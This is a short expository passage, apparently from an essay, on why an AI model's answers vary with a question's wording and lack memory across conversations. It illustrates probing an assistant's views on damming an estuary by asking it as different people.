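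People's answers also change with the wording of a question, as pollsters have long known, but a person usually remembers what they said yesterday and can notice a contradiction. A model starting a new conversation has no record of earlier ones unless the surrounding software provides it, so its consistency has to come from its parameters. To learn an assistant's outlook on damming an estuary, the town would have to ask it as a fisherman, an engineer and a newspaper editor, and then have it draft the planning decision.
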